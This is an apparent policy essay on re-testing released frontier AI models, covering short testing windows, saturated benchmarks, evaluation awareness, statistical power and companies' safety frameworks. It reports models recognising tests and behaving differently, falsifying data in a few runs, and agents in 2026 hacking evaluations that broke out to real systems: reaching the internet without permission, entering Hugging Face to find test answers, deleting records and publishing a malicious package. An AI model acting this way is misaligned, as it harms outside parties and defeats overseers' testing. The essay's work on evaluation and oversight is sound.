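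A short window also limits how many times testers can repeat a test, so they may miss rare behaviour. In one of Apollo Research's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, testers with time for only 100 runs would have had a (1 − 0.0017)^100, or about 84%, chance of seeing no falsification.

Developers have a reason to keep testing short, because a release test needs the finished or nearly finished model and every extra day delays the launch. Evaluators are in a weak position to insist on more time, since companies give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on a company's good side.

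A longer window also has a drawback, because if the developer keeps changing the model during those 20 days, it may release a different version from the one evaluators tested. The AI Security Institute tries to save time by writing and approving its tests before it receives a model. It has also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model. This preparation works for dangers the institute expected, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprise.

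### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI retired two of its older cybersecurity tests for this reason. In ExploitBench, one of the replacements, a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

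Memory may explain part of that score, because the flaws ExploitBench uses are already public. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw but recalled a different one and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ends. On this version, where memory cannot explain the result, Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had known about.

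If a model gets full marks on a test of a dangerous skill, a careful developer assumes that it has the skill, so a saturated test does not by itself lead to the release of a dangerous model. But the score no longer shows how far the model's skill exceeds the level tested, and a developer needs to know this to apply a policy with two thresholds, like OpenAI's.

In OpenAI's biology testing, Astra scored 48% on a test about finding errors in laboratory procedures, well above the 36% that marks the 80th percentile of human experts. OpenAI thinks this test may be close to saturation. To judge whether Astra had reached the Critical level, it introduced three harder tests that use unpublished experimental data. Astra fell short of OpenAI's threshold on all three. However, OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary, and they rest largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The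 tasks are also only stand-ins for dangerous design work. Astra's results are therefore some evidence that it is below Critical in biology, but considerable uncertainty remains.

### When a model recognises the test

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning generated before the answer, and counting how often it mentions that the model may be in a test. This method undercounts evaluation awareness because the chain of thought does not include everything that affects the answer.

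The rate has risen quickly. Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo Research, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that Apollo first saw a model do this unprompted with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. In one experimental model, the rate rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one. When Apollo Research tested Astra, the rate was 41.1% at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. In June 2026, Anthropic found a significantly higher rate in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models.

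In a joint study with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited a model's reasoning to test whether awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. The model misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers removed passages about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. The effect was statistically clear, although Hobbhahn notes that it did not account for all of the model's behaviour.

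Some testers now discount their own results. Anthropic said it would not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios because the model had often recognised the tests, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). Apollo Research did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the model showed high awareness of being tested and the testing window was short.

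More realistic tests help somewhat. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex and had Astra carry on from the middle of each one. Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of them, far less than in Apollo Research's scenarios, though the two teams may have counted differently. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the same tasks was 2.8%, so a test that is realistic enough for one model may not be realistic enough for its successor.

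A model's awareness that it is being tested mainly affects tests of behaviour. If a model completes a difficult attack in a capability test, it is capable of that attack, whether or not it recognised the test. Awareness would make a capability test misleading only if the model deliberately did worse than it could.

### How much a clean result is worth

A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it has the ability, but a failure doesn't prove that it lacks it, because the evaluators may have used a poor scaffold, too few tokens or the wrong questions. The AI Security Institute acknowledged in 2024 that its elicitation still fell far short of the most a motivated attacker could get out of a model.

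A made-up example shows how much depends on the quality of the test. Suppose that 30 of every 100 new models have a dangerous ability, and that the test never raises a false alarm. If the test detects the ability in 70% of the models that have it, it catches 21 and misses 9. Those 9 are about 11% of the 79 models that pass. If the test detects 95%, only about 2% of the models that pass are dangerous. Evaluators rarely know which kind of test they have, because they have no set of models whose true abilities are certain to check it against.

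Two tests of Astra for nearly the same tendency had quite different results. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is very hard or impossible. At the launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time and Astra never did. The AI Security Institute looked for the same tendency in its own simulated hacking exercises. When the instructions left open whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra still took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

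Nothing in the institute's exercises could reach a real system, and Astra often considered that they might be simulated, so the institute is unsure whether the model would do the same in reality. Still, anyone who had seen only OpenAI's test would have put the rate at zero. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

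### Harm before the release test

Even a perfect release test would come too late to prevent harm that occurs while the model is still inside the company. METR pointed to three such dangers in January 2025: theft of the weights, misuse by staff, and harmful behaviour by the model itself. It compares AI developers with researchers who study dangerous pathogens and with developers of nuclear technology. Society requires both groups to take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results of their work.

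METR also objects to companies keeping a model secret until they release it, because by then the public has already borne a risk without knowing. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, secure the weights early and disclose dangerous capabilities even in unreleased models.

Another reason to start earlier, according to Apollo Research, is that a scheming model may be hardest to catch once training is finished. It could pass every release test if it misbehaved only when its developers could not see it, and if its reasoning was too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other situations. The same tendency might still be visible earlier in training. Apollo Research is very uncertain about this and knows of no such model outside experiments, but it wants outsiders to examine checkpoints from the training run.

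### Break-ins during testing

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training runs in May. Agents that were supposed to work separately had begun to leave messages for one another, and some reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed part of this in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

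On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident. It fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed the tests. By 11 July agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, looking for the answers to their test questions. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own models four days later.

OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, and it had not been running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

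Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three similar cases, and the company later found a fourth. All four happened in cybersecurity tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company with a similar name for the fictional target of its exercise, then downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

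Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind and concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. It admitted that its testing before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never set a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no solution within the rules.

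Anthropic has now added such a test. In this simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated beforehand, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do this to a real target. In its September system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low.

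The fourth incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August. Until then, no one had read the evidence in the records of an earlier test. Going back to old test records with better tools or new suspicions may therefore be worth doing before paying for a new test.

The UK's AI Security Institute also had an accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that some of these were against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it improved its security, and resumed most of its evaluation work only around the start of October. Developers launching a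 model in the meantime could not have one of their most experienced outside testers check it for some of the most dangerous skills.

### Whether release is still the important moment

Hobbhahn wrote in an X post that Axios quotes, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He argues that a capable misaligned model will already cause harm during training or internal tests, so he would like outside testing to move into the training period.

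The incidents of 2026 support Hobbhahn's argument about misaligned behaviour, but the argument is weaker for misuse. Before release, an attacker has to work for the developer or one of its partners, or steal the weights. After release, anyone who can open an account can try to get past the safeguards. For biological weapons and ordinary cybercrime, the number of possible attackers still rises sharply at release, so a test shortly before it is well timed. Hobbhahn's argument is therefore a good reason to add earlier tests, but a weak reason to move resources away from the release test.

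### What a later test would fix

A re-test would relieve the time pressure because no launch would depend on it. Evaluators could take the full 20 working days or longer, and they could use scaffolds that did not exist when the model came out. But they would have less bargaining power, because the developer would already have what it wanted. Without a special arrangement, they would also have to test the commercial product, with its safeguards and usage limits.

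Testing again later also helps with saturation, because evaluators can write harder questions between tests. Memorised answers become less of a problem too. If a model's weights stay the same, its training data ends at a fixed date, so any software flaw that researchers disclose after that date is new to it unless it can look the flaw up on the web.

Testing again after release would not remove evaluation awareness, because a model with the same weights will recognise the same kind of test in December as it did in June. Evaluators could build more realistic tests from records of how people have used the model since release, but Astra's results suggest that this only reduces the problem.

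Testing more often does not necessarily make a clean result more convincing either. If two tests each miss 30% of dangerous models and their mistakes are independent, only 9% of those models pass both. But nearly 30% still pass if evaluators run the same test twice with the same scaffold, because the second run misses mostly the same models as the first. A re-test is therefore most useful when evaluators change something, such as the tools, the questions or the people doing the testing.

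A re-test comes even later than the release test, so it cannot prevent harm inside the company before launch. Re-testing also adds risk, because every test of hacking ability with the safeguards off could cause another accident like those of 2026. A developer that repeats such tests every few months needs better containment than OpenAI, Anthropic or the AI Security Institute had that summer.

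## When to test again

Re-tests take staff time, and those that measure hacking ability without safeguards can cause accidents. A developer therefore needs a rule for when to run one. A good rule requires a test before a model becomes dangerous and makes it hard to skip a test whose result might be unwelcome.

### Dates and events that can set off a re-test

The simplest rule is to test at fixed intervals. A developer that tests a model every six months will notice gradual changes, such as cheaper tokens or many small improvements to scaffolds. It may be slow to notice a sudden change, because a scaffold released the week after a test can go unexamined for nearly six months. If the developer publishes its results, outsiders can see whether it tested on schedule. However, it can still rush a test to meet the deadline or rewrite its policy to change the schedule.

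Another rule is to test after a set increase in effective computation, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, a company uses three times as much computation and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so its effective computation grows ninefold. This rule suits large training runs, which a developer can test partway through. It doesn't prompt new tests of a released model with unchanged weights unless the developer also counts later enhancements as equivalent increases in training computation. The developer makes these estimates itself, so a low estimate postpones the test. Several small increases can also add up to more than the set amount without prompting a test if the developer compares each model with the one just before it instead of the last one it fully tested.

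A new version of a model is easy to spot, but a rule that requires retesting only for new versions misses everything people build around the old weights. A developer can also avoid retesting by calling a large change a minor update. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers minor updates, and small models trained to imitate larger ones, when their capabilities have risen unexpectedly and significantly. Detecting such a rise takes testing, so the rule works only if every update gets at least a quick test.

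When a developer adds a tool or permission, such as web browsing or fine-tuning access, it can test the model with the new feature before switching it on. But the developer will not know about most of the tools that customers connect themselves. It could also introduce a powerful feature in small steps, none of which looks significant enough to require a test.

Re-testing when someone publishes an advance in elicitation, such as a better scaffold, most directly addresses growth in a model's capabilities after release. It requires someone to follow the research and decide which of many new techniques matter, and it misses techniques that attackers keep to themselves. A developer that would rather not test can also argue that a new scaffold won't help its own model, which is sometimes true. To leave less room for argument, a developer could name a few public benchmarks in advance and promise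 to re-test whenever anyone raises its model's score on one of them by, say, ten points.

Incidents can reveal problems that no evaluator thought to test for. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent training on a search task exploited a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the task two and a half hours later. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

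A re-test after an incident comes too late to prevent it, and won't happen if nobody notices the incident. Companies can also play an incident down, as OpenAI's on-call staff did with the alert two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can now propose making an incident public, and if staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Re-tests could work the same way, although the company would still make the final decision.

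### How long a safety margin lasts

A developer that chooses a fixed interval also has to decide how long it should be. The right length depends roughly on the size of the safety margin and how fast enhancements use it up.

Suppose a model would be dangerous if it were as capable as one trained with an amount of effective computation D. The release test puts it at D/m, so the safety margin is a factor of m. If enhancements multiply the model's effective computation by g every year, it will have reached (D/m) × gᵗ after t years. It becomes dangerous when gᵗ = m, which gives

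t = ln m / ln g.

If enhancements add a factor of 3 a year, a fourfold margin lasts ln 4 / ln 3 = 1.26 years, or about 15 months. If they add a factor of 10 a year, it lasts about 7 months. The table gives the result for other values. All the values are illustrative, not measurements.

| Safety margin (m) | Enhancements add a factor of 3 a year | Factor of 10 a year | Factor of 30 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
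| 2 | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 4 | 15.1 months | 7.2 months | 4.9 months |
| 6 | 19.6 months | 9.3 months | 6.3 months |

These figures are correct only if the release test measured the model's capability correctly. If poor elicitation made the model look as if it had half its real effective computation, a margin that seemed fourfold was only twofold. With growth of a factor of 10 a year, that margin would last about 3.6 months instead of 7.

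The developer also needs time to run the re-test and respond to the results. If the test takes a month and stronger safeguards take another, a developer with 3.6 months has to start the re-test about seven weeks after the release test. An annual re-test would need at least a tenfold margin at that rate of growth, even with perfect elicitation and an instant response.

Equal intervals do not suit a shrinking margin either. If enhancements add a factor of 3 a year, the model with a fourfold margin should have a margin of 4/3 left when it is re-tested after 12 months, which will last only another three months. If the developer then waits a further year because its policy sets annual tests, the model will be over the threshold for about nine months before the next test. Calculating the next test date from each new result would be better.

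### How uncertain the inputs are

Nobody knows g well. Eli and Joel tried to estimate it in a write-up for SaferAI, an organisation that works on risk assessment for frontier models. They extended the survey by Davidson and colleagues to look for a trend over time, and produced what they call "very rough estimates". They mainly concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that researchers needed to run experiments. They particularly wanted to know how well different enhancements combine, and how much enhancements help on tests of dangerous capabilities rather than on average across many tasks.

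Progress is also unlikely to be smooth. Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and a single new technique with a gain that large could exceed a fourfold margin at once in the skill it improves, whatever the average rate of progress had been.

The size of the margin is also uncertain. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in scaling. A year later, Anthropic reviewed its tests and found that those in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need numerical predictions later.

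These inputs are too uncertain to justify testing every 15 weeks instead of every 20, but the formula is useful for identifying the assumptions behind a schedule. A company that tests every six months is assuming that enhancements will not use up its margin in that time. It should be able to say how large it thinks the margin is and what growth rate it expects.

By the same calculation, open-weight models also need a much larger margin. The Frontier Model Forum lists the reversibility of a release among the factors that affect when to test. Developers cannot recall downloaded weights, so the margin has to last for as long as anyone is likely to use the model. A three-year margin would be a factor of 27 if enhancements add a factor of 3 a year, and a factor of 1,000 if they add a factor of 10. Eli and Joel make a similar point about stolen models, which thieves can keep improving.

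A sensible policy would use both dates and events to decide when to re-test, since dates alone miss sudden jumps and events alone miss gradual change. A developer could run cheap automated tests often and start a full re-test when a score on one of them rises markedly, a listed event occurs or the maximum interval between full tests runs out. Companies' current policies leave much more to the companies' own judgement.

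### Anthropic's move from test intervals to Risk Reports

Anthropic's first policy set a three-month interval between evaluations. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late. It said the delay had given its teams time to improve elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Anthropic also found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and choosing the best of several answers.

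Whether this was a good trade depends on how much a rushed test misses. If enhancements multiply the model's effective computation by 10 each year, it grows by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six. The longer interval is therefore better only if the extra time lets evaluators find capability equivalent to another factor of about 1.8. Chain-of-thought prompting alone had a gain of more than 9 on many of the older tests in the survey, so a developer that had left it out could plausibly benefit more from a careful test than from a frequent one. The case for the longer interval weakens once evaluators routinely use the main techniques.

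The 2026 rewrite replaced the test interval with a publication schedule. Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all the models the company offers to the public, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must also cover internal models that could, through misaligned behaviour or automated research, pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. For each model, Anthropic presents its evaluations, describes the safeguards and estimates the remaining risk.

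This is in some ways broader than a re-test, because Anthropic has to report noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the last report and reconsider its decisions to start using certain models internally. A capability test would not reveal a weakened safeguard or a bad decision about staff access.

Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk for each report, for example by running new capability tests. But its experts decide what that requires, and it has not promised to run new tests every time. It also expects to analyse similar models together. A report could therefore cover a year-old model using results from its release test, even though customers now run it with far better tools. Microsoft's six-monthly assessments are stricter on this point.

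Anthropic must publish an analysis between Risk Reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of discovering that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any of those models. Neither requirement applies when an outside company builds a better scaffold for a Claude model already on sale. Anthropic decides for itself what counts as significant.

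### Acting on expected progress

A developer can also set a trigger for when it expects a danger, before any test has found one. Anthropic does this for AI that automates AI research. One way to meet its threshold is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that it can plausibly attribute largely to automation. It measures progress in aggregate capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. If effective computation normally grows ninefold in a year, at double the rate it would grow 81-fold, which is two years' growth in one.

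Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Acting on a forecast makes sense here, because a company that measures a doubling over a full year will learn of it only after the year ends.

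Anthropic does not have to stop releasing models when one meets the threshold, but it must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. It must also pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap, though GovAI points out that these goals are not hard commitments.

Anthropic had taken a similar approach in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Acting when a model comes close to a threshold gives a company some protection against errors in its own tests.

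Forecasts can also be too optimistic about safety. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires a new form of monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which adds about 20% to the computing cost. The rule covers every model above that level, so monitoring them no longer depends on predicting which ones will misbehave.

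### OpenAI's lower bound and six-monthly decision

OpenAI acknowledges the problem of later enhancements more directly than Anthropic does. Its *Preparedness Framework* describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation keep improving. OpenAI says it accounts for this uncertainty, follows new techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed.

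AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the purpose of such tests is to find an upper bound on a model's capabilities. The criticism is fair because a release decision depends on what a model cannot do. The usual remedy is a safety margin, but OpenAI does not say how large it should be or how long it should last.

The *Preparedness Framework* calls for another review of a released model when the ways people can use it change significantly, rather than at fixed intervals. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. The framework's examples of significant changes don't include improvements that outsiders make to scaffolds, so these would fall under its looser promise to reassess evaluations as needed.

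A fixed date appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the report on each of its most capable frontier models. It will not consider an update necessary in any of three cases:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
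- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- OpenAI considers the model similarly safe or safer, under criteria in the European Code of Practice.

The first exception is circular, because OpenAI cannot know whether the model's capabilities have changed without testing it. It is also unclear whether a model with the same weights and a much better scaffold counts as changed. The second exception is reasonable if the new model replaces the old one. If both stay on sale, the old one can keep gaining capability from new tools while the company focuses on its successor. The six-monthly decision may not cover older models at all once they are no longer among the most capable.

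OpenAI also describes "light touch" evaluations, smaller tests for when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed. A major advance in scaffolds could easily be such a reason. The results help OpenAI decide whether it needs more safeguards or a new report. However, OpenAI says only that it may run these tests from time to time, so it can skip them even after an obvious trigger without breaking the policy.

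OpenAI usefully records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks might no longer hold. If it made those conditions specific, each model would have its own triggers for re-testing. For example, if a model passed because it could not complete a long cyberattack, its record might call for a re-test as soon as anyone demonstrated a scaffold that completed most of the steps.

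These rules may soon change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin reports that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and that OpenAI no longer thinks it suits the systems the company is building.

### Reviews before staff use and before release

In November 2026, OpenAI described staged reviews in which it tests a model when access widens, first to the company's staff and then to the public. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release if the evidence falls short of the required standard.

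When staff use a model, OpenAI applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons work as it does for the public. Before release, it runs further safety evaluations and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. It also reviews the alerts its monitors raised during staff use to see whether the underlying behaviour has changed. The release decision can therefore draw on weeks of real work inside the company as well as the short testing period just before launch.

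A change of stage is a good trigger for a review because a company would find it hard to overlook. OpenAI controls when the change happens and can refuse to go ahead. But each change happens only once, and no later stage follows public release to trigger another review. The reviews fill a gap before release and leave later enhancements to the company's other policies.

OpenAI does test one thing continuously, its sandbox. It has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break through the sandbox's boundaries. This makes sense because each new model may find a weakness that the last one missed. The same reasoning applies to a released model's safeguards when attackers get better tools.

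### How the companies' policies score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI compared the published frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

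Stelling and colleagues count continuous monitoring as part of risk treatment, a category in which the median score was 21% and the best available practices combined would have scored 54%. The category also covers information security and safeguards against misuse, so these scores do not measure testing schedules alone. The case for monitoring also applies to re-testing. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies should keep checking their safeguards after release, because better scaffolds and new kinds of attack can make stronger protection necessary even if the model stays the same.

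Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions. A re-test schedule based on a safety margin needs those conditions, because a developer that has not defined a dangerous level cannot calculate how far a model is from it or how soon the model might reach it.

The scores measure companies' written commitments, and a company may test more often than its policy requires. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so they can't show whether Risk Reports are an improvement. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, and that most described significant actions with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which don't let an outsider tell when a re-test is overdue.

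## How to re-test a released model

An evaluator re-testing a model needs to find out whether the model itself has changed since the release test and what people can now do with it. This takes separate sets of runs, because the evaluator has to keep the tests and tools exactly as they were to detect a change in the model, but use the best tools now available to learn what a skilled user could do.

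A full re-test therefore takes five steps:

1. Fix the exact version of the model and record its settings.
2. Repeat the old tests under the old conditions (the repeat run).
3. Give the model the old tests again with the best current scaffold and a generous budget (the upgraded run).
4. Add new tests.
5. Work out how much of any change comes from the model, the scaffold or the test.

### Fixing the version

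A model's commercial name often doesn't identify exactly which version was tested, because the developer can replace the version behind it. Starace used dated versions in the GAIA study wherever possible, but Google offered Gemini 3.1 Pro only as a preview that outsiders could not tie to a fixed version. Open-weight models are easier to re-test because the evaluator can keep a copy of the weights. A re-test also needs the same settings. Starace left reasoning mode off for every model to control costs, so repeating the study with it on would measure something else.

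The version that evaluators test before release may also differ from the released version. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and recorded its observations on 23 September, and they appeared in the system card in November. A later METR report calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early". Someone who re-tests Mythos 5.2 next year and compares the result with METR's could mistake changes that Anthropic made before release for gains made after it. Repeating the original tests on the released version in its first week would give a baseline that includes those changes.

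### The repeat run and the upgraded run

The evaluator needs to use the same questions, prompts, tools, token limits, number of attempts and scoring rules in the repeat run as in the first. Small decisions about failed attempts also matter. Starace's software automatically re-ran attempts that crashed but never those that ended in a wrong answer, because retrying wrong answers would have raised the model's score.

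METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a routine evaluation of about 1,000 runs, six for each task. In theory the runs take a day, but in practice the software breaks or tasks need fixing, and the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Every repair changes the test slightly, so the evaluator should record it. Scores can also change when only the analysis does. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its published measurements. An evaluator who keeps full records of old runs can score them again with the corrected method.

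The upgraded run takes more skill. METR chooses a scaffold and fixes accidental failures on a small set of practice tasks, then measures the model on a separate, larger set so that it doesn't tune the scaffold to the tasks it scores. Afterwards, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens and looks for reward hacks, in which a model gets credit without doing the task as intended. A new scaffold could easily raise a score through reward hacks alone, so several people review the suspicious runs before METR finalizes the result.

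The made-up results below show how the runs fit together.

| Run | Questions | Scaffold and budget | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release test, June | Old | Old | 10% |
| Repeat run, December | Old | Old | 11% |
| Upgraded run, December | Old | New | 24% |
| New tests, December | New | Old | 14% |
| New tests, December | New | New | 31% |

The repeat run scores one point above the release test, which could easily be chance, so there is no sign that the model has changed. The upgraded run scores another 13 points higher because of the new scaffold and token budget. To find out which mattered more, the evaluator can run the new scaffold with the old token limit. With the old set-up, the model scores 3 points higher on the new questions than on the old ones, so the new questions are probably a little easier for it. An evaluator who had only the first and last rows might attribute the whole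 21-point rise to better tools.

Without the repeat run, the evaluator has results of 10% from June and 24% from December and cannot tell whether the developer changed the model or the tools got better. The right response depends on the cause, because a developer can undo a bad update to its own model, but a better public scaffold may also have made many other models more capable.

Without the upgraded run, the evaluator gets 11% and reports that nothing has changed. This report is falsely reassuring, because the same weights, questions and software will almost certainly produce about the same score however much attackers' tools have improved.

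### How large a change has to be

Scores also vary by chance. A model may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next, and it might have scored higher on a different set of tasks.

Suppose a model solves 10% of 200 tasks in the release test and 15% of a different 200 in the re-test. The standard error, which is the typical size of a difference that chance alone produces, is

√(0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200) = 0.033,

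or 3.3 percentage points. The 5-point rise is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. If the model's true success rate had stayed the same, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 13% of the time. With 800 tasks in each test, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points and the same rise is about 3 standard errors. Chance would produce that only about once in 400 times. Four times as many tasks only halve the error, so precision quickly becomes expensive.

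A difference that is not statistically significant does not show that the model has stayed the same. With 200 tasks in each test, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score runs from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 11.5. A developer that wants to keep its safeguards unchanged should check whether they would still be adequate if the true rise were about 11.5 points.

Using the same tasks both times makes the comparison much more precise, because tasks that were hard for the model the first time are usually hard the second time too. Suppose the model solves 20 of 200 tasks in June and 30 of the same 200 in December. It solves 12 that it failed before and fails 2 that it solved before. The other 186 results don't change, so the standard error of the difference is √(12 + 2), or about 3.7 tasks. The rise of 10 tasks is therefore about 2.7 standard errors, compared with 1.5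 if the December test had used different tasks. If the June and December results on each task were unrelated, there would be about 27 new successes and 17 new failures, and the rise would again be about 1.5 standard errors.

METR's data suggest that pairing can help a lot. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on around a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it has about an even chance of success on each mixed task, pairing makes a small change as easy to detect as tripling the number of tasks would without pairing. Repeated attempts are a poor substitute for more tasks when the aim is to estimate general ability. Under the same assumption, six attempts at each of 200 such tasks would give an estimate only about as precise as one attempt at each of 280.

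Starace also paired the questions when comparing scaffolds. To estimate the uncertainty, Starace drew 5,000 random samples of questions and applied each one to all three scaffolds.

Testing many skills at once can also produce false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, a re-test of 20 skills will show about one significant change on average even if nothing has changed. Evaluators can limit them by deciding in advance which scores they would act on and by checking surprising results on new tasks.

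### Changes that nobody announced

The repeat run can also reveal that a developer has changed its model without announcing it. Interest in such changes grew in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at saying whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its coding answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

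The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had confused behaviour with capability. All the numbers in the test were prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the change in scores was little evidence of a change in mathematical skill. The June version had also begun to put formatting marks around its code, which made the automatic check reject correct code. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime. On the expanded test, accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version, which is about what a model would score by giving the same answer every time.

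The change in behaviour was still real, and it could break software that relied on the old format. But in a test for dangerous capabilities, mistaking a change in behaviour for a loss of skill could hide a risk, because a model that has learned to refuse more questions scores lower even if it is just as capable. Evaluators should read a sample of the failed answers and separate refusals and formatting errors from real mistakes. If the developer will provide a version that almost never refuses, testing it would show whether refusals caused the lower score.

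Asking the model a few hundred questions every week would cost little and would be enough to show roughly when a large change happened. The answers would not show whether the developer had changed the weights, the model's hidden instructions or a filter. Only the developer can say, which is a good reason to require it to keep a dated log of changes.

### Leaked questions and hidden ones

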